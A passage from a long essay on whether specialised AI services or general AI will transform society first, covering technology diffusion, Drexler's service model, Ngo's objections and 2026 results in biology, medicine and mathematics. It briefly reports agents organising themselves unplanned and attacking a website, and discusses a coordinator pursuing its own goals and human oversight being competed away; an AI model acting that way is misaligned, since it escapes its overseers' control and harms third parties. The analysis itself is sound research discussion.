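*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) offers another explanation for the slow start. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology also have to invest in things like training and new procedures, which official statistics mostly miss. Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce 100 units a day, and it assigns ten of them to redesign its work around new computers. Output falls to 90, and productivity seems to have dropped by 10%, though those ten people are building something valuable. Later the same 100 employees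 produce 120 units. Productivity seems to have jumped by a third, but part of the jump is a return on the earlier, uncounted investment.

Measured productivity growth is therefore too low at first and too high later, following a J-shaped path. After adjusting for unmeasured investments linked to computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure. Even this large correction, if it had built up evenly over forty years, would have added less than 0.4 percentage points a year to growth.

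The J-curve also makes weak productivity figures hard to interpret, because we'd see them both in the early years of a powerful technology and if the technology didn't do much. Only evidence about the hidden investment, or many more years of data, can distinguish these cases.

### What history implies for the two milestones

History gives good reason to think that society can be transformed without a general agent. A steam engine could only supply power, but cheap power was useful almost everywhere, and people built the machines that used it. AI that made one widely needed thing cheap, such as the design of new materials, might have a similar effect.

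But people did all the general thinking. They decided what to build, noticed when it failed, and rearranged their factories. The precedent therefore fits Karnofsky's rough definition much better than his science and jobs tests, which require AI to work unaided. It doesn't show that specialised machines could transform society without people to connect them.

A powerful invention can also exist for decades before it changes much. An observer in 1800 could have examined one of Watt's engines and correctly concluded that steam was important, but wrongly expected it to transform the economy within thirty years. If AGI spreads as slowly as steam or electricity did, the economy could look ordinary for a long time after AGI is developed.

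Both lessons depend on AI being enough like earlier technologies. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, concludes that AI appears to have all three features of a general-purpose technology, though its effect on total productivity has been small so far. That makes electricity a reasonable comparison but doesn't show how long the delay will be for AI. The delay was about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity, and any forecast based on them also depends on the starting year chosen for AI. A 40-year delay would end in 2062 if counted from ChatGPT's launch in 2022, or in 2052 if counted from the advances in neural networks of 2012.

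### The argument that AI will take decades

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will diffuse about as slowly as earlier general-purpose technologies. They distinguish four stages: researchers invent a method, such as the large language model; companies turn it into products; people and firms decide whether to use them; and the technology diffuses. Since each stage has its own speed limit, a breakthrough in the first doesn't quickly change the economy.

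Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons for expecting these limits to last. One is that people are slow to trust complicated systems where mistakes are dangerous. They looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or outcomes, including criminal risk and child maltreatment, and found that most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. When hospitals tried a more complex tool for detecting sepsis, it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which made it look much better in testing than it was.

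Products also have to learn from the real world, which can't be sped up like a game. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and better data, but this took more than twenty years because developers could safely expand the driving only a little at a time. Much of what an organisation knows isn't written down, so developers may have to repeat the learning in each industry or even each firm.

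None of this depends on AI models improving slowly, so announcing an AGI tomorrow would not much change Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast.

Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the work of Jeffrey Ding, who studies how technology affects competition between great powers. Ding found that a country's economic benefit from a general-purpose technology depends much more on how well its firms and government use it than on where it was invented. So Narayanan and Kapoor think that which country builds AGI first matters less than which is better at spreading AI through its economy. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies' models were at most 6–12 months behind American ones, but thought China was much further behind in cloud computing, digitisation and workforce training.

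British electrification partly supports Ding's view, since Britain could adopt a technology that others had pioneered. But Britain gained less from it, so the spread of a technology isn't enough unless a country has the skills and management to use it well.

### Reasons AI might spread faster

The most common objection is that AI is already spreading faster. By August 2024, less than two years after the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, whereas personal computers had reached 20% after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that personal computers were expensive and that most people used generative AI only occasionally. Generative AI accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

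In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they concede that instant access to new AI probably speeds up diffusion slightly, but they distinguish access from use. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. In 2026, Carollo and colleagues found that most firms still used AI lightly or not at all, although adoption was growing rapidly.

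Others extrapolate from the shrinking delays. Messer (2026), who founded an AI company, argues in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* that computers took fifteen years to show up in productivity data and that AI will take five to eight. A trend through three or four technologies, each with a debatable starting date, is weak evidence for such a precise forecast, but it is some reason to doubt that AI will take as long as steam.

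Software users also avoid the most obvious expense that held back electricity. A factory owner had to abandon a working building to get the full benefit of unit drive, while an office can start using a new AI model the day it comes out. AI does require new infrastructure, and Carollo and colleagues describe a data-centre boom large enough to raise the price of memory chips. But AI companies and their suppliers pay for most of it up front, much as electricity companies paid for power stations.

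This argument is convincing about buildings but less so about the rest of adoption, because the hidden investments behind the J-curve include those linked to software. Firms could install spreadsheet software in an afternoon and still spend years changing how they worked.

A third possibility, which has no historical precedent, is that AI could do much of the work of its own adoption. An electric motor couldn't redesign a factory, but a capable enough AI could study how a firm operates, connect its databases, write the missing software, train employees, and draft the application to a regulator. A more general system could do more of this work, so the argument applies more strongly to AGI than to specialised AI.

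Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI agents will replace workers without careful evaluation and integration. They also argue that many obstacles to adoption, such as regulation, lie outside the AI, so a better AI can't remove them. In 2025 OpenAI was still sending engineers to help customers such as John Deere use its products, which suggests that AI couldn't yet manage its own adoption.

They acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself. This caveat matters more now because AI tools are already speeding up research, including research on AI, as Carollo and colleagues note.

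### What the comparison can't test

David and Wright warned against using electricity to predict the future of computers. Two technologies might spread at similar rates for unrelated reasons, and a technology's path depends on decisions that people haven't yet made. The warning applies even more strongly to AGI, because humans did the thinking in every earlier technological revolution, whereas AGI could do the thinking as well.

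In earlier revolutions, people who lost their work to machines could move to jobs that machines couldn't do. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the problem that people could rely on brain power when machines replaced muscle, but it isn't clear what they would rely on if machines replaced brain power. The blogger oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, that wouldn't show that AI is continuous with past technologies. We could infer little from a slow start about what happens once AI can do nearly everything its users can.

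How much AGI would shorten the delays depends on what caused them. Some came from a lack of knowledge. Engineers needed a theory of heat to see why high-pressure steam was so efficient, and manufacturers took decades to work out how to lay out an electric factory. An AGI might solve such problems quickly, and its developers could copy the solution to every firm that needed it. Other delays came about because old buildings still worked, power lines didn't yet exist, and laws took time to change. An AGI would help with these too, but someone would still have to pay for the buildings, lay the cables and pass the laws.

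## The argument that many AI services could stand in for one general agent

If AI is to transform society without a general agent, either people will have to connect the specialised systems, as they did with earlier machines, or specialised AI will have to. Drexler argued in a 2019 report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that specialised AI could connect them. He called his model comprehensive AI services (CAIS).

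At the time, much of the writing on AI risk imagined a single machine that pursues its own goals and rewrites itself to become ever smarter. Drexler thought this idea came from modelling AI on an idealised human decision maker. He started instead from how engineers develop AI and what people use it for.

### How services could add up to general intelligence

Drexler's argument has four steps.

1. AI development consists of tasks, such as inventing a training method, writing a test, searching for a better network design or laying out a chip. These tasks are only loosely connected, and none of them requires competence at everything.
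2. AI can take over the tasks separately. Drexler assumes that advances in AI will make it possible to automate or speed up every human task, bit by bit. The parts of AI development that people still do are human tasks, so AI will speed those up too.
3. Automated development yields new services on demand. Some services interpret a customer's request and ask about anything unclear. Others build a system, test it, monitor it in use and upgrade it.
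4. The whole becomes general in reach. If the services can produce nearly any new service that people ask for, together they can do nearly anything, though no single one of them can.

By 2019, AI was finding better network designs and training algorithms, but people still had to define the range of options it searched. Drexler expected AI development to depend on human insight for some time. He also thought that even narrow automation could help people test their ideas much faster.

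This process could lead to an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. But no individual system would have to modify itself, because AI tools would help produce better tools, much as scientific instruments help scientists design better instruments.

Drexler also separates learning from competence. A dentist learns and practises dentistry with the same brain, but AI developers can assign learning and practice to different systems. A training process can draw on millions of miles of driving a day from a whole fleet, while the program in each car only has to drive. On this view, general intelligence lies in the ability to develop new skills, and the products with those skills can be quite limited.

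A service with a narrow job may still need broad knowledge. An excellent translation program might need a lot of knowledge about psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, but it would only turn one text into another.

Someone who expects AI progress to stall will reject the assumption that AI can take over every human task. People who accept it may still doubt that many services could stand in for one general agent, because coordinating the services is also a human task, and a system that could do it well on any project might itself be a general agent.

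### Designing a refrigerator

Suppose a health charity wants a solar-powered refrigerator to store vaccines in remote clinics. One AI service reads the request and asks how many cloudy days in a row the refrigerator must survive. A planning service divides the project into cooling, insulation, power supply and casing. Design services then propose several versions of each part.

Criticism services then look for faults, such as a casing that traps heat or a battery that nobody near the clinics sells. Drexler would have rival critics compete to find flaws, with no memory of earlier projects, since that would make it hard for them to collude with the designers. A testing service simulates the designs that pass this review. The charity's staff see three of them, with the costs and risks of each, and choose one. Once clinics have the refrigerators, a monitoring service collects reports of breakdowns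 and sends them to the designers.

Suppose that no existing service can predict how a new insulating foam will age. The planning service passes the problem to a development service, which gathers data, trains a model to make the prediction, tests it, and adds it to the collection. Without the development service, the charity would be limited to tasks that its existing services could handle.

Each service has a bounded job, with limited time and resources, so it would gain nothing by stopping the charity from cancelling the project. Drexler also thought developers could train a design service to give good advice without training it to get the advice accepted. Some services might be agents, such as a robot that assembles the prototypes, but agents would be one type of product among many.

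A similar arrangement could run a laboratory, so a collection of services could amount to PASTA, Karnofsky's term for AI that automates all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. But if people still have to do a tenth of the work at their old pace, research can get at most ten times faster, however quick the services are. Automating half of the work would at most double the pace, and automating 99% could make it at most a hundred times faster. A collection of services could therefore be very useful for years and still fall well short of PASTA because of a few tasks that no service can do.

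### Ngo's objections

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, discussed the model with Drexler several times and explained his doubts in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a post on the blog Thinking Complete. He accepted much of the near-term forecast and found it plausible that AI services would replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. For example, a program might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding law as people do. Ngo and Drexler could therefore both imagine transformative AI arriving before AGI. They disagreed about how well a collection of services would compete with a unified agent, and whether the collection would become such an agent.

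Ngo doubted that every task could be split among separate services. To write the post, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went, and draw on a lot of background knowledge. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. He accepted that an AGI might have parts, but objected to requiring that people specify, or at least understand, what each part does. Developers were already getting better results by training whole systems at once and letting the training determine their internal structure.

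Drexler answers that "service" describes what a system does and leaves open how it works. Developers could train an essay-writing service all at once, and it could be as opaque inside as any other neural network. He also points out that human organisations divide up complex work, and that AI systems trained on apparently indivisible tasks often learn to divide them internally.

Ngo objected that if any useful computation counts as a service, then each lobe of the brain is a service too, and a collection of services could be as dangerous as any other mind. Drexler's model works as intended only if each service is big enough to do a whole job well but limited enough for people to know what the job is. Much engineering work can probably meet both conditions, but writing a book or running a negotiation might not.

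People use much the same mental abilities for most of what they do. Ngo argued that if many services need the same abilities, it would probably be more efficient to combine the services into one system. That system would be even more useful if it could learn new tasks as quickly as people do, without retraining. It would then be the kind of AGI that the services were supposed to make unnecessary.

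Drexler could reply that sharing knowledge doesn't require merging the services. The translation program shows that a system can know a great deal and still have one job, so developers could use the same broad training for a translator, a tutor and a legal assistant. This answers the point about efficiency better than the point about speed. When a customer makes an unusual request, a collection of services may have to develop a new service, while a general system can attempt it without that step. A firm that gets many such requests might well prefer the general system.

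In Drexler's model, people stay in charge of the services, but Ngo expected competition to make firms reduce the human role because people slow things down. He argued that a company would have no reason to keep a chief executive who couldn't improve on an AI's strategy or on another AI's execution of it. The narrow systems might then merge into one that makes all the decisions, perhaps with an unlimited goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reported that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

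But Drexler thought the pressure to hand decisions to AI was weaker for strategy than for tactics. Traders and armies may have to let AI act for them when fractions of a second matter. Deciding whether to enter a market or start a war allows more time and carries higher stakes, and people can evaluate an AI's advice before acting on it. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so leaders could get most of the benefit while keeping their authority.

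Leaders may well want to keep their authority, but shareholders can replace a company's leaders. If firms that left strategy to AI kept earning more, shareholders might decide that a human chief executive was an unnecessary expense. Drexler's argument is more convincing for governments, whose leaders don't usually answer to investors.

**The coordinator becomes an agent.** Combining services to do unfamiliar tasks requires a broad understanding of the world. A coordinator that can do this for almost any task might also have to carry out long-term plans. If it has goals of its own, it can use the services to achieve them. Limiting each service would then do little to limit the system as a whole.

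Ngo guessed that Drexler would propose building the coordinator out of bounded services too. The 2019 report describes one way to do part of the coordinator's job. Software can represent tasks and services as points in a mathematical space, with similar ones close together, and send each task to the nearest service, or to a development service if nothing is near enough. This might find the right program to model the refrigerator's foam, but it wouldn't decide whether to sacrifice battery life for a cheaper casing, or notice that the charity really needed better roads.

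Ngo expected unified agents to overtake collections of services eventually, because they would be more efficient internally and put more effort into improving themselves, so he thought safety researchers should concentrate on agents. Drexler didn't deny that people might build such agents, but he thought that by then the world could already have highly capable services, including security services strong enough to contain them.

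### How language models changed Drexler's view

By 2023 large language models such as GPT-4 could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. Drexler reviewed his report that year and thought its abstract model still fitted reality well, although the technology was very different from what he had expected. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but found that one general technology could provide many of them.

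He took this as a lesson about specialisation. Developers can adapt a general model to a particular job with extra training, or just different instructions, and it often does that job better as a result. So a general model can make specialised services much easier to build.

Language models also supported his distinction between learning and acting. Ngo had thought that developers might reach AGI by training agents in simulated worlds, since people learn by interacting with their surroundings. But GPT-4 acquired most of its broad knowledge from text, without first pursuing goals in a real or simulated world.

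But by 2023 Drexler thought that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a collection of services. They showed how one system could have many abilities, and they could play the part of a goal-seeking agent when prompted. He concluded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them.

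Drexler still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents were more valuable or safer than the alternative. He preferred what he called "open agency", in which task-focused AI systems work together in a structure that people can inspect and direct. The main difference from the original model is that the planner, the designer and the critic could all be the same language model with different instructions.

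### AGI as a society of agents

Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) make a related proposal in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*. They argue that AGI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any single model, and they compare this to major transitions in the history of life, such as the appearance of multicellular organisms. The DeepMind Institute, where researchers from Google and DeepMind publish essays in a personal capacity, published the essay in September 2026.

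Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, quotes their claim that an agent "appears singular, but is a multitude", by which they mean a temporary combination of models, memories and tools. They expect much of a network's intelligence to lie in the rules, procedures and feedback that connect its members. They also think a well-organised group can often outperform a single model that is nominally smarter.

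Bratton and Agüera y Arcas had developed similar ideas with the sociologist James Evans in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans et al., 2026). They argue that past leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation rather than better individual brains. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy. They think AI institutions could work like a courtroom, which functions because the roles of judge, attorney and jury are well defined, regardless of who fills them.

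Evans and Agüera y Arcas's most direct evidence about AI concerns what happens inside a model. They took part in a study of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers found that this reasoning resembled a debate among people with different views, who questioned and corrected one another. Encouraging the models to reason this way improved their accuracy on hard problems. Developers hadn't trained the models to debate, but rewarding correct answers alone made such debates more common.

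This is good evidence that debate helps AI to reason. It doesn't show that a group of narrow systems can replace a general one, because every debater was the same broadly trained model. The historical examples have the same limitation. The scribe didn't understand the whole economy, but he was a generally intelligent person who could have learned another trade. Drexler's services don't need generally intelligent members. Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, from the 1980s, comes closer to Drexler's idea. *Societies of AI minds* (Coyne, 2023) quotes Minsky's view that intelligence can arise from parts that each do something "that needs no mind or thought at all".

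Differences between the members of a group also matter, because copies of the same model might all miss the same thing. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that deep scientific breakthroughs should come from AI agents that think in different ways, not from one superintelligent agent.

Another essay from the institute, *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), lists better coordination between agents among four routes from AGI to superintelligence. *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) argues that the economy changes fundamentally when agents can coordinate well enough, and that tests of one system working alone don't measure this ability. If this is right, a laboratory could build an AGI that matched people on every individual test and still see little change until its copies worked well together.

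### What had happened by late 2026

Drexler was right that AI systems would increasingly divide up work. *The Dot and the Swarm* (Mollick, 2026) describes coding tools that create extra agents when a job needs them. When Mollick asked OpenAI's Codex to brainstorm article ideas, it created three agents. After he described teams of brainstormers, researchers and test readers in a few sentences, it created thirteen.

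Mollick had expected people to design these organisations carefully, as they design companies, and admits he was wrong. The clearest example is OpenAI's use of thousands of agents for its September 2026 proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI set the goals, divided the agents into a few groups and redirected them once, while Codex passed the best ideas between groups. The agents exchanged about 2.7 million messages in 88 hours, or more than eight a second, which is too many for a human manager to read.

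This example fits Drexler's view that basic research can proceed with little human guidance. It doesn't fit his original picture of specialised parts, because one advanced general model powered the agents. The agents also worked out most of the division of labour themselves, whereas Ngo feared the services model would require people to do this in advance.

It is harder to tell how much the group's size contributed. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that large groups of agents will dramatically increase capability. The Navier–Stokes result shows that a large group can solve a very hard problem, but not how well a few agents would have done with the same model and computing time. The model and the organisation probably both mattered, and a fair comparison would have to vary them separately.

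Ngo's argument about shared abilities has held up better than the idea of building a separate system for every job. Developers spend heavily to train one model broadly, then use it for many purposes. General models now coordinate other agents, so the coordinator he worried about exists in an early form. Mollick describes an incident in which agents organised themselves into teams in ways nobody had planned and attacked a website. This incident is a reason to doubt that limiting each agent's role is enough to keep a group under control.

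Drexler also underestimated the demand for general assistants. In October 2026 the most popular app in Apple's App Store was Meta's Muse, a personal agent that can read its user's messages and act without waiting for instructions. It noticed that one of Mollick's airline credits was about to expire and, when he asked, contacted the airline for an extension. Muse is still a service, but a far less bounded one than translation.

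Ngo and Drexler both thought that narrow services could replace people in most difficult jobs well before a general system existed. This forecast has held up less well than the arguments they made separately. Models that can attempt almost any mental task arrived while people still held most of those jobs. These models may not be AGI under the stricter definitions, but they make it less likely that a collection of purely specialised systems will transform society first.

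An organised group of models might qualify as AGI even if no single model ever does. AGI would then arrive when someone assembled the right group, perhaps from models that had been available for months, and testing each model alone would not detect it.

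## Which results came from specialised AI and which from general models

When Ngo and Drexler debated AI services in 2019, most of the systems they discussed did not exist. By the end of 2026, both specialised and general AI had produced results that outsiders could check. The results from specialised AI are mostly in biology and medicine, and they give some idea of how far narrow systems alone can go towards transforming society.

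### AlphaFold and its effect on research

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which helps determine what the protein does. Biologists can read the chain cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Over about fifty years, they had worked out roughly 130,000 unique structures. In late 2020 Google DeepMind showed that its program AlphaFold 2 could predict shapes almost as accurately as experiments, and it later released about 200 million predictions for free. AlphaFold 2 only predicts protein structures, so it is as clear a case of specialised AI as AlphaGo.

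In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, the economists Hill and Stein (2026) found that biologists published new experimental protein structures at almost the same rate as before AlphaFold, even though this was the work it seemed most likely to replace. Biologists used AlphaFold's predicted shapes as starting templates for interpreting their experimental data, especially when nobody had solved the structure of a similar protein.

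Hill and Stein then followed research on about 547,000 proteins from 2017 to 2024. Only about 8% of these had been solved, meaning they had an experimental structure, before AlphaFold, so the predictions gave biologists much more new information about the other 92%. Solved proteins already had at least nine times as many papers each, so Hill and Stein compared growth rates instead of numbers of papers. Research on the unsolved proteins rose by 16–25% relative to research on the solved ones, or by 35–40% when counting only 2024. For example, if papers on solved proteins rose from 1,000 to 1,100 and papers on unsolved proteins rose from 100 to 134, the relative rise would be about 22%.

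A relative rise shows that biologists shifted their attention, but they may not have done more research overall. Hill and Stein found no significant rise in early tests of whether potential drugs bind to the newly predicted proteins. Their estimates are noisy, and drug companies keep much of this work private, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Hill and Stein suggest that knowing a protein's shape isn't enough to start a drug project, because biologists must first use cells and animals to show that the protein matters in a disease.

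According to Google DeepMind (2025), a study it supported by the research group Innovation Growth Lab (2025) found that researchers who used AlphaFold submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. That is hard to reconcile with an unchanged total, unless the users were a minority or other researchers slowed down. The users may also have been more productive to begin with, since Hill and Stein cite evidence that the most productive structural biologists were the most likely to adopt AlphaFold. I would put more weight on the total because it doesn't depend on who chose to use the program.

 

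AlphaFold 2's influence may still be growing. Innovation Growth Lab found that citations of it were still accelerating five years after release, while citations of other major biology research from the same period had begun to level off. The lab attributes its success to the problem, which was holding back a whole field, had a vast number of possible answers, and had enough training data. How far specialised AI can go depends partly on how many other problems share these features.

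### Cancer screening and a new drug

Better evidence on medicine comes from Sweden, where researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast cancer screening. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, a program that analyses mammograms decided whether a scan needed one radiologist or two, and helped them spot suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported these results:

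| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists using AI therefore found more cancers with less reading, and without raising more false alarms. The last row matters most for patients, since cancers that appear between screenings are ones that screening missed or that grew quickly. The groups, each of about 53,000 women, differed by about 11 cases on this measure, which could easily be chance. Gommers and colleagues could conclude only that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse on it. Radiologists still read every scan, so the program changed how a hospital divides up one task.

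Rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is a test of AI earlier in the process. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis, and existing drugs slow the disease but don't reverse it. According to Insilico Medicine (2026), which developed rentosertib, one of its AI programs identified the protein TNIK as a promising target and another designed a molecule to block it. People connected the two steps and ran the laboratory tests and trials, which makes this a small version of the services Drexler describes.

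In the Phase 2a trial of rentosertib, 71 patients in China took a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could forcibly breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 mL on the highest once-daily dose and fell by 20.3 mL on the placebo. With only about 18 patients per group, a few unusual patients could change these averages a lot, and the trial mainly tested safety. Insilico's planned Phase 3 trial should give a much clearer answer, with 320 patients taking rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks without knowing which.

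Insilico reports taking 12 to 18 months to choose a molecule for preclinical development, compared with 2.5 to 4 years by traditional methods. That saves one to three years per drug, but clinical trials still take years. Even if rentosertib works, it will treat only one disease.

None of these systems is close to changing the whole economy. If a country spends 0.1% of its income on reading medical scans and AI halves the cost, the country makes a one-time saving of 0.05% of its income. Saving 1% would take the same success in twenty activities of that size. AlphaFold could matter more than this arithmetic implies, because other researchers build on its predictions, but the lack of an effect on early drug research shows how slower steps can limit the gains.

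### Mathematics moves to general models

In mathematics, specialised systems led at first. In 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 systems had together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which was enough for a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language. A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, working in ordinary English, solved five of that year's six problems and reached the gold-medal standard.

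In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought that no arrangement could do much better than a carefully spaced grid. The model found an infinite family of arrangements whose advantage over the grid keeps growing as the number of points increases. OpenAI said the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model that was not trained specifically for mathematics or for this problem. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* also describes it as a language model trained for general reasoning.

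General models then took on much harder problems. OpenAI's September proof showed that the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", predicting infinite speeds in a fluid that starts out moving smoothly. OpenAI used 10,000 agents, according to Quanta Magazine. The same month, Anthropic's Claude converted the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of computer-checked code (Udinmwen, 2026, *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*). The conversion took 11 days, though people had expected it to take years.

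On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people had compiled the code within about a day, and several independent checkers had accepted it. They also confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis and not a subtly different one. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran separate checks and found no errors.

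Claude is a general language model, but it didn't work alone on the Riemann hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the work, which took about six weeks. Alpöge combined two ideas in a simpler setting and steered Claude to the right analogy, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Nobody has shown whether Claude would have found the proof without him, or with a less expert partner. Lean also let them trust an argument too long for anyone to have read.

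The proof is very strong evidence of ability but almost no evidence of transformation, because mathematicians had long assumed the hypothesis was true and had already written hundreds of works on what would follow from it (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Its practical effects may come later, from new methods in the proof.

### What the shift means for which comes first

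In mathematics, general models have overtaken the specialised systems that once led. This weakens the forecast that specialised AI will transform society first. Suppose a forecaster gave that outcome a 40% chance, and thinks the events in mathematics were twice as likely if general systems will transform society first. Her estimate should fall to 25%.

How far it should fall depends on how typical mathematics is. Language models learn from text, and mathematicians write their work down in words and symbols, whereas proteins don't come with written explanations of how they fold. A comparison of the results also shows that mathematics has unusually fast and reliable tests.

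| Result | AI that produced it | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Specialised | Comparison with structures from experiments |
| More cancers found at screening | Specialised, with radiologists | A trial of almost 106,000 women, over years |
| Rentosertib | Several specialised programs | A 12-week trial, then one lasting 52 weeks |
| Unit distance problem | General model | Outside mathematicians read the proof |
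| Navier–Stokes equations | Thousands of agents using a general model | Lean |
| Riemann hypothesis | General model, with a mathematician | Lean, within about a day |

Williams suggests that the ability to prove great theorems may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so the same model might struggle to plan a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods to work for "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. These views are partly compatible, since neither a wedding plan nor a drug has a quick, definite test. Even if a general model proposed a better molecule than Insilico's programs did, patients would still have to take it for a year to test it.

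The comparison is also somewhat unfair to specialised AI. A trial that reports in 2026 usually tests a system from several years earlier, while a general model's proof can appear within weeks. Specialised medical systems built in 2026 may be much better than the record suggests.

Specialised AI could still transform society without AGI, even though general models have proved theorems. Those proofs are evidence about what developers choose to build and what works best, so they can change how likely this outcome seems.

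### When a general model is only a tool

Results are harder to classify when someone uses a general model for a single job. Suppose an energy company uses a general model only to design batteries. The model has no internet access and can't take on other projects, and engineers review every design. If the batteries eventually transform the economy, it is unclear whether to credit specialised AI or a general model.

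The model was specialised in its use, since it did one bounded task, but general in its ability, since it could also have drafted contracts or taught chemistry. If it was capable enough to count as AGI, then AGI existed before the transformation, though no general agent was involved. If it fell short of AGI, society was transformed without AGI, though not by the kind of narrow program people usually imagine. Either case meets Karnofsky's rough definition of transformative AI.

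Some specialised systems are built on general models. Google DeepMind made AlphaProof, for example, by training a language model to write formal proofs. General models can also use specialised programs, as Claude did with Lean, and a biologist's AI assistant could look up a protein structure that AlphaFold predicted.

If ability determines whether a model is general, a general model restricted to battery work is still general. The battery company could give its model a wider job just by changing its instructions and permissions, but no such change would let AlphaFold write an email.

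## Economic models of general AI: when capability becomes growth

Economists study how much richer AI could make a society by using models, which are sets of equations about who does which work and how much it produces. They can use a model to work out what follows from an assumption, such as AI doing 80% of all work, but not to predict what will happen. This helps identify what two people must disagree about if one expects ordinary growth and the other expects explosive growth.

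### Output as a combination of tasks

Many of these models treat the economy as a list of tasks. Building a house takes plans, concrete, plumbing and a permit, and extra plans don't make up for missing plumbing. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, tasks are like left and right shoes, and a surplus of one is useless. At one half, a 10% fall in a task's relative price raises its relative use by only about 5%. At one or above, enough of one task can make up for a shortage of another at any level of output.

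The arithmetic is simple when the elasticity is one half:

output = 1 ÷ the average, across all tasks, of (1 ÷ the output of that task)

Every task starts with an output of 1, so the economy's output is also 1. If AI takes over 80% of the tasks and can do them without limit, 1 divided by output shrinks to zero for those tasks. It stays at 1 for the other 20%, so the average across all tasks is 0.2, and the economy's output is 1 divided by 0.2, or 5.

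This result assumes that every worker stays in the same task. If the workers whose tasks AI took over all move to the remaining 20%, each of those tasks has five times as many people and produces 5. The average falls to 0.2 × 1/5, or 0.04, and output rises to 25. The same calculation applies to other shares.

| Share of tasks AI does without limit | Output if workers stay in place | Output if all workers move to the remaining tasks |
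|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 80% | 5 | 25 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

The human tasks are a bottleneck that caps growth however good AI becomes at everything else. With workers in place, a tenfold productivity gain on AI's 80% of tasks would raise output to 3.6, and a thousandfold gain would raise it only to 4.98. Extending AI from 80% to 90% of tasks does far more, because it doubles the cap. In their introduction to *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek credit the economist Ben Jones with a similar finding about research, that covering many tasks matters more than superintelligence at a few.

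The cap can still be very large. If output rose 25-fold over 30 years, the economy would grow by about 11% a year, several times faster than Britain's did at the height of its industrial revolution. The same rise over a century would be 3.3% a year. So AI could transform society while people still did a fifth of all tasks, if the change came quickly enough.

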